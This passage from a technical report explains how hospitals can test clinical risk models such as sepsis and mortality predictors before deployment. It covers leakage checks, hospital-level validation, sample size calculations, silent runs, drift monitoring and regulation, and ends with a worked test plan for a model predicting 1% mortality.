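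Local tuning appears to help, but no study here compares tuned and untuned copies of version 2 on the same patients. All four systems in the four-system study had tuned version 2, so the effect of tuning cannot be separated from that of the new algorithm. The tuned model at Mass General Brigham did better than the untuned model at the hospitals in the same region studied by Tuttle and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.89 against 0.86 by patient and 0.84 against 0.62 by prediction. But the two studies used different versions of the Sepsis-3 definition and different prediction-level calculations. The patient-level gap is also small, and the untuned model's 0.86 is higher than the tuned model's result in Michigan or Oregon.

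A model with many false alerts can still help patients if staff respond well to the correct ones. MetroHealth reports that emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's sepsis alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. That study predates version 2, so it suggests even the weaker, earlier model could be useful in the right workflow. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a study of Epic's scores for 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals, found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective alert system when staff only have time to respond to a limited number of patients.

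## Tests that expose these failures before deployment

A hospital can look for most of these failures before a model affects any patient. The tests below start with those that take the least time and money, so little of either is spent on a model that fails early.

### Fix the use and check the timing of every column

Before seeing any results, the hospital should write down which patients get a prediction and when, which outcome counts, what staff will do after an alert, and the predicted risk that triggers one. These choices can affect the result as much as the algorithm does. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, had a much lower AUROC among admitted patients than across all encounters. The hospital should choose the risk threshold based on how staff will respond to an alert. In net benefit terms, a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary responses for each useful one.

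A data engineer and a clinician go through the columns and note when each value reaches the database, which can be later than the time attached to it. If staff take a blood sample at 07:00 and the result arrives at 08:10, a prediction at 08:00 cannot use it. They also mark columns that reflect a decision staff have already made, such as an antibiotic order or a referral to palliative care. The team rebuilds the test table with only the values available at prediction time and scores the model again, with and without the marked columns. If the score drops sharply on the rebuilt table, the original score relied on information the ward would not have. If it drops sharply when the marked columns are removed, the model relied on what clinicians already suspected.

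Testing each column alone also helps. If a single column reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on an outcome that is hard to predict, someone should find out how staff fill in that column.

Some researchers leave a time gap between the inputs and the outcome. Liao and Voldman used a six-hour gap to give staff time to act on a prediction, and excluded patients whose outcome fell inside it. This removes some easy cases in which the outcome was already under way, but ward staff cannot know in advance which patients to exclude. The patients seen in deployment will therefore differ somewhat from the test patients.

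These checks require days of staff time but no new data. They miss errors in the timestamps, for example when a nurse enters several readings at the end of a shift and records earlier times for them.

### Split by patient, by time and by hospital

Each way of splitting the data answers a different question.

| Split | Patients the result applies to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| By patient, at random | New patients from the same hospitals and years | Any cohort shift |
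| By time | Later patients at the same hospitals | Differences at other hospitals |
| By hospital | Patients at hospitals absent from training | Changes over time |
| By hospital and time | Later patients at hospitals absent from training | Changes after the test period |

Splitting by time needs reliable dates, which public data may lack. MIMIC-IV, for example, gives researchers only an approximate three-year window for each admission.

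Leave-one-hospital-out cross-validation tests a model on each hospital in turn after training it on all the others. With five hospitals, the team trains on B, C, D and E and tests on A, then trains on A, C, D and E and tests on B, and so on. In each round, the team must repeat every step that learns from data, including scaling, filling in missing values, choosing columns, tuning and recalibration. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study that predicts sepsis deaths from gene activity, follows this rule with four cohorts. In an additional check, it also chose a tuning setting by leaving out one of the three training cohorts at a time. With a tabular foundation model, the test hospital's rows must also stay out of the context.

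Internal-external cross-validation uses the same rotation, with hospitals or periods as the groups, and then fits the final model to all the data. This makes use of every patient but leaves the final model untested on new patients. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) explains that cross-validation estimates the average performance of models built by the same procedure, not the performance of one particular model.

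Splitting by hospital requires data from several hospitals in a common format, which can take the most effort. Liao and Voldman found no match in eICU for 15 of their MIMIC-IV variables. They also had to merge the names for culture sites, 57 in one database and 20 in the other, into 14 categories.

### How well cross-validation predicts results in a new hospital

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays at 46 eICU hospitals to test whether a model works at hospitals it wasn't trained on. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals and tested it separately on each of the others. The model predicted death in hospital from 82 features, mostly measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care.

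Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.854 and a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.998. The results at the new hospitals were scattered around these values. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cross-validation overestimated performance at new hospitals, but not by enough to matter in practice.

That conclusion applies to the average hospital. At individual hospitals, AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. Some of this spread is due to chance. For a hospital with 500 stays and 45 deaths, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.85 would run from about 0.78 to 0.92. Chance could therefore explain the highest AUROC but probably not the lowest. At the hospital with a ratio of 0.56, the model predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred, and the cross-validated ratio did not reveal this.

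A later test was less favourable to random splits. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) used 103,438 heart tracings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They held out one source at a time and used only the other four to estimate how well a model would do on the held-out source. The table shows the average error of these estimates, in AUROC averaged across diagnoses. A positive number means the estimates were too high on average.

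| Model | Random four-fold cross-validation | Leaving out one source at a time |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | Less than +0.001 |
| Transformer (a deep network) | +0.040 | −0.030 |
| Residual network (a deep network) | +0.112 | −0.006 |

The two studies are compatible. Johnson and colleagues trained on about 23 American hospitals that used the same remote monitoring service, so a new hospital of that kind differed little from those in the training data. Leinonen and colleagues had only four training sources, which differed in country and in how doctors labelled the tracings. A random split across many similar hospitals may estimate performance at a new one accurately enough, but a team with a few dissimilar hospitals should test on whole hospitals left out of training.

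The estimates from leaving out whole sources were still imprecise. Their errors varied between sources with a standard deviation of 0.026 to 0.137, usually more than with random splits, so the method can be accurate on average but still give a poor estimate for the next hospital.

### Compare with simpler models

The team should compare a candidate model with logistic regression, tuned gradient-boosted trees and whatever score the hospital already uses, using the same patients, prediction time and test split. Each needs suitable data preparation, especially for missing values. The team should tune every model with similar effort, using only the training data. At the speed Prior Labs reports for TabArena, the full LightGBM search would take roughly five hours for 40,000 rows.

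This comparison shows when a model's added complexity brings no benefit. It can also show what a model relies on. For example, if a logistic regression given only the pattern of missing tests performs nearly as well as the full model, the full model probably depends on local testing habits. The comparison can't detect flaws that all the models share, such as a column that leaks the outcome or a poor outcome definition.

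A model trained only on local patients is another useful comparison, though it needs a lot of data. At the largest test hospital in the study by Johnson and colleagues, the model trained elsewhere had an AUROC of 0.849, while a local model reached 0.614 with the smallest training sample and 0.796 with 2,400 patients. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

### Validate externally with enough events

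External validation on the hospital's own past patients detects poor ranking, inaccurate risk estimates and unhelpful alerts. It misses later changes, faults in the live data feed and how staff respond.

Many teams aim for at least 100 or 200 events. *External validation of clinical prediction models* shows by simulation that this can be too few. For a model that diagnoses blood clots, the 95% interval for the calibration slope had an average width of 0.46 with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. With 100 events, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an interval from 0.77 to 1.23.

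*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) replaces such rules with a calculation. The team validating the model decides how wide the 95% confidence interval may be for each performance measure, calculates how many patients each measure requires, and uses the largest number.

The ratio of observed to expected events is the easiest case. With π for the event rate and SE for the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

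patients needed = (1 − π) / (π × SE²)

Suppose 2% of patients have the outcome and the hospital wants a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.25 around a ratio of 1. The standard error of the log ratio must then be ln(1.25) / 1.96, or about 0.114, so the hospital needs 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.114²), or about 3,800 patients.

The calibration slope also depends on how widely the model's predictions are spread. The formula from Riley and colleagues can be written as:

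patients needed = 1 / (SE² × I × V)

Here I is the average of p(1 − p) across patients, where p is the predicted risk. V is the variance of the predicted log-odds, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). If the model is well calibrated, has an AUROC of 0.80 and gives bell-shaped scores, I is 0.01865 and V is 1.32. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 then requires a standard error of 0.051, which takes about 15,600 patients.

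The next table adds the other measures for the same model. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for sensitivity and positive predictive value. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the event rate, so its maximum is 1.

| Measure | Expected value | Target 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
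| Observed/expected events | 1 | 0.80–1.25 | 3,800 | 76 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 | 3,800 | 77 |
| Standardised net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.21 | 0.11–0.31 | 5,800 | 115 |
| Calibration slope, looser target | 1 | 0.85–1.15 | 6,900 | 139 |
| Positive predictive value at 5% | 9.5% | 7.5–11.5% | 9,300 | 185 |
| Calibration slope, stricter target | 1 | 0.9–1.1 | 15,600 | 312 |
| Sensitivity at 5% | 42% | 37–47% | 18,700 | 374 |

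Whittle and colleagues expect that estimating the calibration slope will usually require the most patients, as it did in their examples. For a rare outcome, estimating sensitivity can require even more, because only patients with the outcome count towards it.

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed spread of predictions. Riley and colleagues needed 9,835 patients with 177 events in their example, a model for heart valve failure with an event rate of 1.8%. That is far fewer than 15,600, mainly because that model's predictions were more widely spread. When they instead approximated the spread by eye with a bell curve, the required sample fell to 4,555 patients, because the curve implied an event rate of 5%.

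Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, therefore recommend deriving the spread from published histograms or a pilot sample. They recommend inferring it from AUROC, as was done for the table above, only as a last resort. Their free software, pmvalsampsize, does these calculations.

A hospital with a fixed dataset can reverse the calculation to estimate how precise its results would be. With 5,000 patients and 100 events, the same model would have an interval of about 0.82 to 1.18 for the slope and 0.76 to 0.84 for AUROC. These intervals are narrow enough to expose a large failure but too wide to choose between two good models. A hospital with 8,000 eligible patients a year would need about two years of records to reach 15,600 patients, although extracting past records may take only weeks.

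### Report the spread between hospitals and subgroups

An average across hospitals can hide a hospital where the model fails, so a report should give results for each site with intervals. It should also estimate how much of the spread is real. A simple method subtracts the variance expected from chance:

real variance between sites ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose that AUROCs at 20 hospitals have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the typical standard error of each hospital's estimate is 0.037. The variance in true AUROC between hospitals is about 0.0025 − 0.0014 = 0.0011, which gives a standard deviation of 0.034. About 95% of similar hospitals would then have a true AUROC between 0.75 and 0.89. A hospital considering the model needs this range more than the confidence interval for the mean, which would be much narrower.

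Subgroups by age, sex, ethnicity and type of admission need the same tests, but they often contain few events. In a subgroup of 2,000 patients with a 1% event rate, the interval around an observed/expected ratio of 1 would run from 0.65 to 1.55. Finding no significant difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that the model performs equally well in each. The analysis takes little extra work once the validation data exist, but checking dozens of subgroups will produce some apparent failures by chance.

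### Run the model silently

In a silent run, the model scores patients using live data, but staff do not see the scores. Because earlier tests used cleaned extracts, a silent run can reveal problems they missed, such as laboratory results that arrive too late, a column that is empty in the live system, a changed unit or far more alerts than expected. The team should also recompute a sample of the scores from the extracted records, since a different score for the same patient means the live model is not the one that passed validation.

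Because nobody acts on the scores, alerts cannot change the outcomes or the labels. This gives a cleaner test of accuracy than live use, but no evidence about how staff will respond or whether patients will benefit. Answering those questions requires a trial or at least a staged introduction.

The main drawback is the time required. A hypothetical hospital with 20,000 admissions a year and 1% mortality would see about 50 deaths in three months. That is ample time to find faults in the feed, but with so few deaths, the interval around an observed/expected ratio of 1 would run from 0.76 to 1.32.

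### Monitor the model after it goes live

Monitoring should begin with simple checks, such as the share of missing values in each column, the units and the number of alerts per day. These can reveal a broken data feed within hours. Outcomes arrive later, and if they are rare, the team can check calibration and positive predictive value only every few months.

Successful alerts make those checks harder to interpret. Suppose the model correctly predicts 20 deaths among 200 flagged patients, and the resulting care prevents half of them. Only 10 patients die, so the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. Recalibration would roughly halve the predicted risks, so a patient at 8% would fall below a 5% alert threshold and no longer be flagged. Before recalibrating a live model, the team should find out what staff did after alerts.

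Several methods are designed to detect harmful shift without outcome data. A simple one trains a classifier to distinguish local patients from the development patients. Leinonen and colleagues used this approach to measure how different their five sources were. The classifier can show that the columns differ, but not whether the difference makes the model's predictions worse.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed a monitor called CALD for TabPFN and TabICL. It works as follows:

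1. The user sets aside some cases with known outcomes, called the anchor set.
2. The model predicts outcomes for a batch of 128 new cases whose outcomes are unknown.
3. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network towards two goals, to predict the anchor cases correctly and to contradict its own first predictions for the new batch.
4. It then measures the error on the anchor set. If the new cases resemble the anchor cases, the two goals conflict and the error stays high. If the new cases are unfamiliar, the network can contradict itself on them while still learning the anchor set, so the error is lower.
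5. It compares this error with the errors from 50 batches known to be normal, and raises an alarm if it falls in the lowest 5%.

If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee holds only if the settings are fixed in advance. For their main results, Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting using data they knew had shifted, although a fixed setting detected shifts about as well on average.

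The monitor was tested on 14 datasets, and a shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. On six of the seven harmful shifts, the better of the monitor's TabPFN and TabICL versions raised an alarm for at least 99% of batches. Results on the medical datasets were less consistent.

| Data | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Batches with an alarm, TabPFN | Batches with an alarm, TabICL |
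|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Cancer in tissue images | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Readmission with diabetes | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |

For readmission, the monitor raised an alarm almost every time even though accuracy had improved. A hospital could treat an alarm as a reason to look at the data, but not to switch the model off. The heart disease result shows that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove the model is safe either.

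Nguyen and colleagues state that the monitor does not cover pure changes in the event rate, engineering errors, or changes in the link between features and outcome. No method can detect a change in that link without labels, as in the earlier example where treatment improved for patients with a high lactate.

The study's definition of harm also works poorly for rare outcomes. If a model flags nobody and mortality doubles from 1% to 2%, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, so the shift would count as benign.

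A model designed to cope with shift still needs monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which its developers pretrained on synthetic data that change over time, but every harmful shift in the benchmark remained harmful.

### Reporting standards and local testing

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers following it should describe the patients, predictors, outcome, sample size and missing data, and any differences between the development and test data. If they corrected for class imbalance, they should say why, how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

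PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. A study that honestly reports a poor test can still satisfy TRIPOD+AI, so a buyer needs both tools, though neither shows whether the model will work in the buyer's hospital.

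Many US hospitals have used models without testing their accuracy on local data. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system, had high operating margins or built their own models were more likely to test.

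These answers are weak evidence of the quality of the tests, because a hospital that checked one AUROC on 20 events could answer yes. A later paper, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, uses more detailed survey questions about the proportion of models a hospital has evaluated, and counts a hospital only if it has evaluated most or all of them. It also counts monitoring after introduction separately from checks of accuracy and bias.

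In the 2025 survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed predictive models themselves, after adjustment for other characteristics. An independent hospital that depends on a supplier's model may also lack the staff to test it.

### US and EU rules

US federal rules put more of the burden on suppliers than on hospitals. Since January 2025, certification requirements have obliged makers of certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how those tools were validated. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements. A hospital can protect itself by asking for the same information in its contract.

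The Food and Drug Administration regulates some prediction software as a medical device, but the law exempts certain decision support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Since May 2025, an anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. None of these rules requires a hospital to test a model's accuracy on its own patients before using it.

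In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device and usually needs an assessment by an independent body. Hospitals that build devices for their own use face lighter requirements under certain conditions. The AI Act will also require suitable data, declared accuracy, and monitoring by both suppliers and users of such software. These duties do not yet apply in late 2026. They were originally due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

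### Why validation expires

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no amount of testing can validate a model permanently. Patients and measurement procedures differ between hospitals and change over time, so a successful validation is evidence about a particular place and period.

Despite this argument, a hospital has some reason to trust earlier results, because good results at many varied hospitals make success at the next one more likely. Not every model decays quickly, and the boosted trees tested by Uddin and colleagues showed no visible decline in Boston through 2022. The argument is best understood as a reason to attach a place, a date and a version to every claim that a model works.

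Version matters especially for tabular foundation models because their predictions change without retraining when a hospital replaces TabPFN-3 with TabPFN-3.5 or adds last month's patients to the context. After either change, the hospital should repeat at least the calibration and threshold tests.

### A test plan for a model with 1% mortality

A hypothetical hospital has 20,000 adult admissions a year, 200 of which end in death. It wants to predict, 24 hours after a patient arrives, whether the patient will die during the stay. If the predicted risk reached 5%, an alert would prompt a senior doctor to review the patient the same day.

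The supplier reports an AUROC of 0.85. If that holds, and the scores are bell-shaped and well calibrated, the model will raise about two alerts a day, find 35% of the patients who die and be right in 10% of its alerts. The hospital sets these limits before seeing any results:

| Test | Pass | Stop or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Use and timing | Every input is available at 24 hours | An input arrives later or reveals the outcome: remove it, retrain and start again |
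| Leaving out each of the development hospitals | Expected range for new hospitals stays above an AUROC of 0.75 | The range goes lower and nobody can explain which hospitals are at risk |
| Comparison with logistic regression, tuned LightGBM and the current warning score | Higher net benefit at 5% than all three | A simpler model does as well: use that one |
| External validation on the last two years (40,000 admissions, 400 deaths) | 95% intervals: AUROC above 0.80, observed/expected deaths within 0.80–1.25, slope within 0.8–1.2, net benefit above 0 | Only the risks are wrong: recalibrate and test on other patients. AUROC or net benefit fails: stop |
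| Sites and subgroups | No group with 50 or more deaths has an observed/expected interval entirely outside 0.80–1.25 | A group fails: find the cause before using the model for those patients |
| Three-month silent run (about 50 deaths) | At least 99% of patients scored on time, scores match recomputed ones, one to three alerts a day | A feed fails or scores do not match: fix it and restart the run |
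| Live monitoring, with inputs checked daily and outcomes quarterly | Inputs and alert numbers stay close to those in the silent run | A feed breaks, or a quarter has 75 deaths where the model predicted 50: suspend alerts and investigate |

The plan uses two years of past admissions because one year has too few deaths for these limits. With the 200 deaths in one year, a perfectly calibrated model would fail the observed/expected test nearly one time in four by chance. With the 400 in two years, it would fail about one time in a hundred. The limit for live monitoring is also wide enough to prevent most false alarms, since 75 deaths in a quarter is about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected 50. A quarter with far fewer deaths than predicted also calls for an investigation, but it may mean that the alerts are preventing deaths.
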